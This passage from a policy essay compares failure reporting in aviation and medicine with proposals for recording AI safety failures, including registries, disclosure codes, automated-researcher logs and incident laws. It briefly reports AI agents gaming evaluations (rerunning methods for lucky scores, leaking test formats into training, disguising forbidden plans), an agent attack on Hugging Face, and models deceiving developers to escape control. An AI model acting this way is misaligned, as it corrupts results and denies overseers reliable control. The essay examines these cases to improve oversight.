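Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are confidential at first and later become anonymous, because NASA keeps a reporter's name only while its analysts may still want to phone that person.

Follow-up questions are valuable because first accounts tend to be poor. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, repeats a saying from aviation safety that early reports are usually wrong. People who receive a fully anonymous report have only what the writer thought to include.

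Recipients of anonymous reports also find it harder to spot false ones. They can't check whether the writer was present, and one person with a grudge can send five reports that seem to come from five witnesses. The recipient of a confidential report can ask for details that only a witness would know, and a liar who has given a name takes some risk. NASA gives up part of this advantage when it destroys the original report, because no one can go back to the reporter if somebody later disputes the record.

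Confidential reporting can still expose the reporter, since a file can leak, a new manager can break an old promise, and a lawyer can demand the names. The choice between anonymous and confidential reporting therefore depends on how many more people would report if they could do so anonymously. Suppose that investigators can work out what happened in 80% of confidential cases but only 40% of anonymous ones. An anonymous system would then need more than twice as many reports to explain more failures. It might get them where people distrust every possible recipient, but probably not where a trusted outsider like NASA exists.

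NASA also receives over 100,000 reports a year, so it is much easier for a pilot to stay anonymous than it would be for someone in a field as small as AI safety.

### The versions in medicine

England's National Health Service (NHS) set up its National Reporting and Learning System in October 2003. The system held about 30 million records when it closed in June 2024, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. Its successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events, opened in July 2021 and receives about three million records a year. Reporting was largely voluntary under the old system and remains so. Staff can now also record risks and examples of good care.

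An NHS hospital worker normally enters an incident in the hospital's own software, which copies it to the national system. In aviation, reports go first to NASA rather than to people with power over the reporter. Removing names from the national NHS copy does not hide the reporter from a manager who can read the local one.

NHS England also routinely shares the national data with the Care Quality Commission, the hospital regulator, so that hospitals do not have to report the same event twice. NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* asks staff to leave out details that identify anyone. Software redacts any that staff include, and data officers correct its mistakes.

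In the United States, hospitals can send reports to a *patient safety organisation*, an outside body that analyses events from many hospitals and returns advice. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes this material confidential and largely keeps it out of lawsuits, though patients can still use their own medical records as evidence. This protection applies to the report, whereas the FAA promises not to penalise the reporter. The federal agency that oversees patient safety organisations has issued standard definitions and forms so that the organisations can combine reports from different hospitals.

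The Anesthesia Quality Institute runs the Anesthesia Incident Reporting System, an American scheme for a single specialty. Anaesthetists can report anonymously, or give a name so that the institute can ask them questions. The 2005 Act covers the reports because the institute is a patient safety organisation. The institute also publishes selected cases for other anaesthetists to learn from. Offering both routes seems sensible, since the institute can receive reports from people who would never give a name and still question those who will.

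Hospitals also hold closed meetings, often called morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors review deaths and complications with their colleagues. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* (Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi, 2014) lists such reviews among the main ways of looking for unsafe care that led to a death. The participants aren't anonymous, but they are protected because the discussion is private, and many American states have laws that limit its use in court. Colleagues can question the doctor directly, so the meetings are a good way to understand a single case. But the lesson may never reach anyone outside the department, just as the 1974 warning never reached anyone outside United.

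Legal protection has limits in medicine too. RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse, mistakenly took a paralysing drug from a drug cabinet instead of a sedative. A court convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect and sentenced her to three years' probation. Carole Hemmelgarn, a patient-safety advocate, argued on Freakonomics that prosecutions like this create silence and solve nothing. This is her judgement, not a measured fall in reporting, but nurses deciding whether to report a mistake are likely to remember the case.

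### How much harm the systems catch

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much harm hospitals' own systems detect. The inspectors took a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, and had doctors search the patients' records for harm caused by care. They then asked each hospital whether it had recorded those events.

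HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reported the first results. The figures for the second study, published in 2025, come from HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
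|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients who suffered harm | 27% | 25% |
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 |
| Captured events that led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

The last two rows for 2025 cover only the 48 captured events for which the inspectors had enough information. The 14% may be slightly too low because the inspectors asked about events that were two years old, and some hospitals may not have disclosed reports they considered confidential. Classen and colleagues (2011) also found a far larger number of harmful events by reviewing records than hospitals had learned about from voluntary reports.

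Even the most severe harm can go unreported. In the 2012 study, staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The hospitals in the 2025 study were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

The rise in captured events may not mean that staff became more willing to report, because the earlier study counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted those captured by other kinds of surveillance. Of the 94 events captured in the later study, 54% were found through a review of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. Hospitals seem to have become better at looking for harm, which is useful but does not depend on staff reporting it.

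Fear may also explain less of the underreporting than the aviation model assumes. When the inspectors asked hospital administrators about the missing events in the first study, the administrators thought that staff had not regarded most of them as reportable:

| What happened | Share of all 293 events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff probably did not see it as reportable | 62% |
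| Staff usually report such events but did not this time | 25% |

Staff tended to report mistakes, but many of the harmful events involved no obvious mistake. Others were known side effects, or happened so often that people stopped noticing them. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common cause of harm. If they had also reported all the events in the last row, the capture rate would have risen only to 38%.

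The administrators were partly guessing, and nurses who were afraid to report were unlikely to tell them why. But the later study supports their explanation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and thought the hospital should have captured only 8% of them. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. A promise of confidentiality doesn't help when people see no failure to report, as Kulveit's account of researchers' drifting beliefs would also predict.

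A clearer definition of harm might help more. For the first study, the inspectors interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals. None of these hospitals had a list of events that staff must report, and the inspectors recommended creating one. In 2025 they were still asking federal agencies to agree on common definitions. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* lists that recommendation as not yet carried out, with progress updates due in October 2026 and February 2027.

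Hospitals often failed to report events even when reporting was compulsory. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but they reported only five. Some staff had misunderstood the rules, and others could not say whether anyone had made a report. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals volunteered seven reports on the other 79 events, which no rule covered.

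These counts leave out anything hospitals sent to patient safety organisations, because the 2005 Act protects that information. The confidentiality is meant to encourage reporting, but it also makes it difficult for outsiders to find out how much reporting there is.

### Why report counts cannot rank safety

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) shows why a hospital unit that reports five times as many errors as another could be the safer of the two. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer drug errors.

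Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. Separately, she surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and the rates were higher in units whose members thought better of their managers. The rank correlation between errors and the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

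Edmondson's explanation was that the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors, not that they made more of them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, although one unit clearly did not fit. The manager of the most open unit considered a non-punitive environment essential, whereas in the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

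The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts. This difference further supports the idea that good managers mainly affected what people chose to reveal.

An alternative explanation is that the best managers worked in the busiest units, where staff gave more drugs and so made more errors. Edmondson's data provide some evidence against this, because busy units should also have had more unpreventable harmful drug reactions, and those showed no relationship with leadership.

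With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected.

She is more confident in her later account, *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety* in Behavioral Scientist, than in the paper. In the later account, she presents as important support for her explanation a survey question about whether the unit holds mistakes against people. In the paper, the correlation between answers to that question and error rates was 0.44 and not statistically significant.

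The warning about counting reports holds even if Edmondson was wrong about these eight units. Suppose staff on one ward make 20 errors per 1,000 patient days and report 75% of them, while staff on another make 40 and report 10%. The first ward has 15 reported errors and the second has four, so the safer ward looks almost four times as dangerous. If its manager loses a bonus as a result, the staff will learn to report less. Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because the share of errors that staff report can change.

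Government regulators in England nonetheless used data from the national system to assess hospitals, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015).

### Filing cabinets and investigations

Macrae argues that medicine copied the wrong part of the aviation model, and that "we collect too much and do too little." When an airline finds a faulty wire in one aircraft, it checks every other aircraft of that type. The original hope was that hospitals would respond to reports in the same way. Airlines could do this because they already had decades of experience investigating serious accidents. Hospitals lacked that experience and built databases instead.

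Hospitals have encouraged staff to report as much as possible, on the theory that more reports indicate a better attitude to safety. But repeated reports of the same problem suggest that nobody has fixed it. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents that Macrae cites from the English system, and hospitals could count falls more reliably in other ways. Airline investigators, by contrast, worry that too many reports will make them miss the important ones.

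Macrae proposes that hospitals ask staff to report specific kinds of incident, with a residual category for surprises, and that an independent team manage the reports. Managers would have to account for the improvements they made after an investigation, not for the number of incidents on their wards. Macrae had an interest in this argument, as a paid consultant on patient safety and an adviser to the parliamentary inquiry that recommended an independent investigator for England. The American inspectors had no such interest, and their figures support the main complaint. In the first study, hospitals changed a policy after five of the 40 events that staff had reported.

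Staff often do not hear what happened to their reports. In *Learning from patient safety incidents*, nurses on a ward for patients recovering from anaesthesia described reporting as a closed loop between the reporter and management. They were frustrated by the lack of feedback and wanted meetings where everyone could discuss the incidents. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) argues that reporting systems are overwhelmed and would do more good by helping each hospital learn from its own incidents.

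Other researchers replied that large collections of reports are still useful. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a response to Macrae, agrees that collecting more reports for their own sake is not the answer. But it came from a group that had analysed more than 50,000 reports from English and Welsh primary care and had developed a method for drawing lessons from the written descriptions. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, share the complaint that health services have concentrated on receiving reports rather than responding to them, but think that systems with large numbers of incidents are uniquely able to draw attention to some risks.

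On this view, the purpose of reporting is to discover hazards, so a low capture rate matters less than it seems. Suppose a faulty model of pump harms 30 patients a year across a country, each in a different hospital. If each case has an independent 14% chance of being reported, a hospital with a case will most likely receive no report, but the national system has about a 99% chance of receiving at least one and a 94% chance of receiving two or more. The reports would still not show how many patients the pump had harmed.

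Macrae accepts much of this, and agrees that nobody designed these systems to measure safety. Publicising a hazard makes people look for it and report it more, and Macrae welcomes this bias, though it would ruin a statistical study. The main disagreement is about how much anyone can learn by analysing the reports without investigating the incidents.

The pump example also assumes that someone recognises the two reports when they arrive. NASA receives about 400 reports each working day, and two experts read every one. The NHS receives about 8,000 a day. NHS England hopes that machine learning will help, but software can only find what staff write down. If staff think of the harm as routine, as they did with catheters, the chance that they report it may be far below 14%.

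### Whether reporting has made anyone safer

Macrae cites a 2008 warning from England's National Patient Safety Agency as a strong example of learning from serious incidents. The warning was about hydrogen peroxide, a disinfectant, in the water supply for kidney patients on dialysis. Dialysis brings a patient's blood close to a large volume of water, so contamination that would do little harm in drinking water can be dangerous. The chart near the Gipper beacon is a better-documented case of a correction, because the FAA confirmed the hazard and gave a date for removing it.

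However, another of NASA's examples of a successful alert concerned a problem with procedures at Charlotte airport that the airport already knew about. The airport concluded that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. NASA's briefing gives the total number of alerts but not how many led to a correction, which would be a better measure of success.

Evidence that reporting systems reduce harm overall is much weaker. Sehgal describes their impact as mixed, and lists poor reports and a lack of lasting change among the obstacles. NHS England cites a 2019 forecast that its patient safety strategy could save almost 1,000 lives a year, but the new reporting system is only one part of that strategy.

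The American studies allow a rough check of whether reporting reduces harm. Between 2008 and 2018, the share of harm that hospitals captured rose considerably, even allowing for the change in method, while the share of Medicare patients who suffered harm fell only from 27% to 25%. This does not prove that reporting was useless, because patients may have become sicker and 57% of the harm events in 2018 were not preventable. But hospitals made only five policy changes in response to the 293 events in the first study, so reporting was unlikely to lower the rate of harm by much.

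## Ways to record failures in AI safety, tested against the evidence

Most proposals for recording failures in AI safety resemble ones that medicine or the social sciences have already tried. Each addresses only some of the reasons people don't report failures, so it can work as intended and still leave most failures unrecorded.

### A registry of experiments

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee to publish the result of every registered experiment, as with a registered report. This could get failures published that researchers would otherwise never write up, and it would make disguised failures easier to catch. It would not help someone who is afraid to talk about a colleague's failure.

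After setting out the idea, Scher decided it probably wasn't a good one. One worry was that others learn almost nothing from a team's failed attempt at a technique unless they believe the team was competent, so somebody would have to screen the work. The people best able to do that may have more valuable things to do.

The survey experiments that Franco and colleagues followed suggest that reviewers should screen plans before the work starts. If reviewers have approved a plan, critics cannot easily blame a null result on careless researchers. Letting people file plans without review would take less work, but psychologists who did so reported success about as often as those who filed no plan. An unreviewed registry would still show how many experiments people had begun.

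Reviewing plans for the registry might save more time than it takes. If two people each spent three hours on a plan, reviewing 300 plans a year would take 1,800 hours, or about one full-time job. Three researchers who spend two months on a dead end use nearly 1,000 hours, so the registry would save time overall if it kept two such teams a year from repeating a known dead end. Even if a reviewer's hour were worth three times as much as a researcher's, the registry would need to prevent only about six repeats a year.

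Low take-up is a more serious problem. Scher thought the registry would need a lot of support from researchers and would miss private work. Medical researchers mostly ignored voluntary registration until leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials, and many American trials still lack posted results despite a legal duty to post them. In machine learning, the NeurIPS conference held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that such initiatives drew few submissions compared with the main conferences. A voluntary registry would probably attract the most careful researchers, who have the least to hide. More of the others would register if funders or conferences required it.

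Scher was unsure how a registry would affect which projects researchers choose. If they could see each other's plans, they might avoid all trying the same bad idea first, or they might crowd into whatever their colleagues are doing.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows that a registered safety study is at least feasible. It tested whether safety scores change when developers place a model inside a *scaffold*, software that organises the model's work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model. The study tested each of six models directly and with three kinds of scaffold, and produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

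Under the plan, written in advance, an average difference of less than two percentage points would count as negligible. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points each, within that margin. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently in part because it stripped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. The margin makes the two null results more useful than most, because readers can conclude that any average effect is probably under two points. A study that reports only that it found no effect may have been too small to detect one. However, the averages hide large differences between individual models.

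The plan also kept a mistake on record. Gringras had registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and later realised that the questions did not test a safety property. An addendum to the plan introduced a proper sycophancy test, and the original questions stayed in the paper as a control. Without a public plan, a researcher could have dropped them without anyone knowing. The scoring method also mattered, because a simple keyword rule for spotting refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

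One finished paper cannot show whether registration reveals more failures. To find out, someone would have to check what happened to registered safety studies that never became papers.

### Journals and workshops that welcome null results

A new venue can help only if researchers write papers, and most of the null survey experiments never became papers. But many of the researchers had given up because they expected rejection, so a venue that openly invited null results might persuade some people to write them up.

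The founders of a new peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment plan to pay reviewers and to publish each accepted paper with a short guide in which the reviewers describe the paper's contribution and caveats. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. This format could suit null results well, because reviewers could say in the guide whether an experiment was a fair test that found nothing or a flawed one. Lee wanted failure reports to make this distinction.

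But null results are not among the journal's priorities. It will begin with mainly theoretical work and does not yet plan to publish replications. When a reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental design, an organiser replied that this was probably a low priority, though the editorial board would decide. The organiser expected publication bias to affect foundational research less than psychology, and compared registering such experiments to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics.

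That argument works well for proofs, which readers can check whatever the author hoped to find. It is weaker for experiments on language models, since Vaccaro showed how easily researchers can get the result they want by changing the set-up. Theorists also abandon approaches without telling anyone. The organiser invited evidence that publication bias is a serious problem in alignment research, but nobody has measured it. Editors could therefore keep treating the problem as minor, because the field has no record that would show its size.

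Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want more funding for workshops that reward negative results. They praise a NeurIPS workshop on the science of deep learning that ran a challenge to debunk common beliefs in the field. Such a challenge gives researchers a reason to publish a failure that overturns a common belief, but little reason to publish one that only shows their own obscure idea didn't work.

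Scher suggested two cheaper measures. Senior researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants to cover the time needed to write them up, which researchers say they lack. To stop people from running easy projects that are likely to fail just to get a grant, a funder could restrict the grants to projects listed before anyone knew their results.

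### Lists kept by funders

A funder already knows every project it paid for, including the ones that produced nothing. It could publish the list of grants when it makes them, and later report how many had succeeded, failed or remained unclear, without saying which were which. Readers would get a failure rate, and grantees would not have to write papers. Sempere did something similar for the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from outside the fund, but he had to label a quarter of them too obscure to judge, whereas the fund could have asked the grantees.

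Experience with trial registries suggests that a funder would need to set a deadline for reporting each outcome and follow up with grantees who miss it. Funders are well placed to do this because many grantees hope for another grant, but that hope also gives grantees a reason to exaggerate.

Navaie proposes that funders check a random sample of projects against what the researchers said they had produced, and publish the combined results. If 20 of 200 grantees have exaggerated and a funder checks 20 projects at random, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one, so the public would probably learn that the problem exists. But each grantee who exaggerated has only a 10% chance of being checked. Whether a 10% chance deters exaggeration depends on what the funder does to the grantees it catches.

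Navaie also wants funders to set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent claims. Researchers hesitate to criticise a colleague's work partly because doing so looks like a personal choice, and a grant would make it part of their job. They might still hesitate if the claim came from one of the funder's favourite grantees.

Publishing totals can unintentionally reveal which grants failed. If a fund reports that all three of its grants for a particular method failed, it has in effect named all three. If it raises its count of failures from six to seven in a month when only one project was due to finish, readers can work out which project failed. Publishing once a year and merging small categories would prevent most of this. Grants that the Long-Term Future Fund keeps private at the grantee's request could also count towards the totals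 without appearing on the public list.

It is harder to make sure the funder judges fairly. A fund that needs donations has a reason to call a disappointing project "promising", so an outsider should assess the outcomes against aims the applicants wrote down at the start. This assessment could still miss harm done by a research group that delivered everything it had promised.

### A confidential reporting body

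Some people know about a failure in a project they did not run but would be afraid to publish anything about it. An independent body could take their reports in confidence, as NASA does for pilots, and publish the lessons.

In AI safety, removing names from a report may do little to hide which organisation it describes. Suppose someone reports that a company trained a very large model to stop concealing its mistakes, and that the model got better at concealing them. If only four organisations could have run an experiment of that size, a reader guessing at random would have a one-in-four chance of being right. Most readers would do better, because they would know something about the four. For example, if one had recently advertised jobs for this sort of work, and a reader thought it three times as likely as each of the others, the chance would rise to one in two.

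The body could adopt a rule that it publishes a report only if at least five organisations fit the description. That rule would block this report and every other report about experiments that only four organisations can run, including many experiments on the most powerful models.

Each way round the rule has a cost:

| What the body does | What readers can infer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the full description | One of four organisations | The company is easy to guess |
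| Leaves out the size of the model | One of perhaps twelve | Readers can't tell whether the problem affects small models |
| Waits for a second company to report the same failure | At least two of four | Others may repeat the mistake in the meantime |

Waiting for a second report makes it more likely that any particular company was involved, but shared embarrassment may be easier to bear. The three companies that did not run the experiment also have good reason to deny it, and if they all did, everyone would know which company ran it, despite any of these precautions. To prevent this, all four would have to agree beforehand never to confirm or deny a report.

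None of this protects the person who made the report from their employer, because the company recognises its own experiment. If six employees knew the result, each has a one-in-six chance of being the source, and the one who complained about it in a meeting is a likelier suspect. A pilot who reports to NASA is harder to identify because a very large number of people might have made the report. A reporter in AI safety would therefore depend less on careful editing than on a binding promise that the company will not look for the source or punish them.

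The body could pass reports privately to other developers instead of publishing them. Cotra says that people have tried to share evidence privately between AI companies and found it very difficult. Private sharing would also exclude scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress. Cotra would rather make as much evidence as possible public, so that readers can judge both the companies and the people who investigate them. An edited report from an unnamed source is poor evidence by that standard.

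Many reports might be more useful as leads. The body could try to reproduce the failure on a model that anyone can download and publish its own experiment. Readers could check the evidence, and the report's source would be much harder to identify. This would not work for failures that appear only in the largest models, and an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a reported failure would prove little.

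Like hospital reporting systems, such a body would also miss failures that nobody involved recognises. But if it received only a few dozen reports a year, it could investigate each one, as Macrae wanted hospitals to do.

### Disclosure in stages

Every remedy so far raises information hazards, which a company can also use as an excuse for keeping quiet. Navaie's code of research practice is meant to separate real hazards from excuses. It has four levels of disclosure, illustrated here with a filter that failed to block some dangerous requests.

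| Level | What researchers release | For the failed filter |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, tests and overall results, with data where the law allows | Everything, including the requests that got through |
| L1, redacted | The same, without the sensitive parts | The method and the failure rate, but not the requests |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The requests, to testers at other laboratories |
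| L3, delayed | A notice now and the material later | The requests, once developers have fixed the filter |

A committee decides on any restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert, though a company's own safety team can replace the outside expert if the technical knowledge is proprietary. The committee must write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or limited access would prevent it. It must also choose a level of restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. A public log records what sort of material the researchers withheld and which committee members approved withholding it. Anyone can appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members must be new.

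The log would work rather like a registry entry for an unpublished trial. Readers would not see the result, but they would know that it existed and when it was due for review. Many sponsors of registered trials let deadlines pass when nobody chased them, so someone other than the researchers would need to track the review dates.

Publishing even a notice could be risky. Scher worried that if a registry left out dangerous research, a novice could find dangerous ideas by looking for the gaps, but also thought this argument was too broad, because it would count against any clear overview of a field. A narrower version seems harder to dismiss. If researchers register a plan and restrict the result only when a dangerous technique works, the restriction reveals that it worked. A committee could avoid this by choosing the level of disclosure when the researchers file the plan, so that successes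 and failures on a sensitive topic get the same treatment.

Navaie intends the levels to cover commercial secrets as well, but the committee's questions are all about misuse. A company that wanted to hide a failed safeguard from its competitors could not fill in the form honestly, and might be tempted to invent a hazard. It would be better to let companies claim commercial confidentiality openly, with an expiry date. The lead researcher, who sits on the committee, also has a conflict of interest when the material describes the researcher's own failure.

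Companies have little reason to adopt the code unless others do too. Navaie acknowledges that a laboratory would take on extra documentation and hostile checks while its competitors carried on as before, and suggests that conferences, funders and regulators impose the requirements on everyone. The requirements would depend on the claim. Early exploratory work would need little more than clear labels on speculation, while research meant to steer a wider agenda would have to report null results. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs testing, ideally by comparing projects that follow it with projects under the old rules.

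### Complete logs from automated researchers

People leave failures out of the record partly because writing them up takes time. Time is much less of an obstacle when AI agents do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and testing them on small models. They tried 1,601 methods in all.

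Before each test, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, the reasons for it and the data it would use. The system then froze the paper so the agent could not revise its reasons after seeing the score. A second model rejected the proposal if the code differed materially from the paper's description. A separate evaluator then scored the method, and the result went to a forum that the other agents could read. In effect, every attempt was preregistered, and the failures were as easy to find as the successes.

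A little evidence suggests that sharing the results helped. In a test on sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score when they could read one another's results, and 17.1% when they could not. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The forum also contained successes, and nobody tested the effect of sharing only the failures.

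A full log also lets readers correct for selection. Chen and colleagues point out that the best score for each problem is biased upwards because it was the highest of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would exceed its true value by nearly eight points on average. A reader who saw only that score could not tell it was inflated. The team also tested its chosen methods with an audit that had not been used to choose them, and most of the improvement remained.

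The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. Human researchers do this too, but their extra runs are seldom recorded. Other agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the team reported as its best came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring. In that case, even a complete log could be unreliable.

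Even if the log is complete, it may not be very informative. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so a method that failed might have worked with more time or on a larger model. Other researchers can learn from the 1,601 experiments only if the company releases the log.

What the agents read before they start also matters. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% belonged to a single family. Chauhan warns that automated scientists will inherit the gaps in the literature they learn from. For example, a system asked for ways to improve self-control might go wrong without inventing anything, by building on the theory that willpower runs down with use because it found the many early studies in favour but missed a large replication that found little support.

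Chauhan estimates that such a system could exaggerate the existing bias by a factor of 2.18, the product of 1.4 for finding papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for judging the result. Chauhan chose these numbers with related research in mind but did not measure them in a working system, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The agents may also have converged on a method because it works, rather than because the literature misled them. On two of the ten problems, they switched to another approach when it scored better. They could switch because a test took half an hour. A misleading literature would do more damage where each experiment takes weeks.

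Chauhan proposes a machine-readable database of null results that lists the hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size and source of each. Scher had also thought that automated researchers might use thousands of minor negative results that no person would read. But recording null results may not be enough. Chauhan cites a study in which a version of ChatGPT wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers and never mentioned the papers' problems. A null result would have to be attached to the claim it contradicts, so that a system looking up the claim would almost certainly find it.

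### What incident-reporting laws cover

Governments have begun to require reports when AI goes badly wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires them from developers of the most advanced models. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

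Under SB 53, a large developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the report must describe the incident, give its date and state whether it involved a frontier model. Another law firm, Sidley Austin, notes that members of the public can report incidents too. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

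The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft or loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm.

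That narrowing soon mattered when California said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also proposed covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

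The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It defines these mainly by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents might not be. The same event could have to be reported in Europe but not in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

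Even a reportable incident may teach other developers very little. California exempts the reports from public records requests, although officials can share them within government. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. Hospitals had the same problem with reports that nobody investigated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Californian law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but says the state must still ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

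Most failed interventions would fall outside these laws however well officials enforced them. The duty begins when a model does something dangerous, but a safety method can fail without that happening. For example, sparse autoencoders proved worse than a simple probe, and no model harmed anyone. OpenAI found in its own tests that its training had failed to make GPT-6.1 Astra honest enough to release, and California does not count deception that a developer deliberately provokes in a test.

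A legislature could cover some of these cases by building on SB 53, which already makes large developers publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A further rule could require a company to announce when a safeguard named in its framework turns out not to work, but allow a delay if attackers could exploit the news. Companies might respond by describing their safeguards more vaguely, so the rule would also need to set how specific the descriptions must be.

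Harm done by the field as a whole is even harder to record, because it has no single date, model or responsible company to enter on a reporting form. If research on human feedback did speed up a dangerous race, as Ngo argues, it did so over several years, through the work of people at several organisations and the reactions of investors and competitors.
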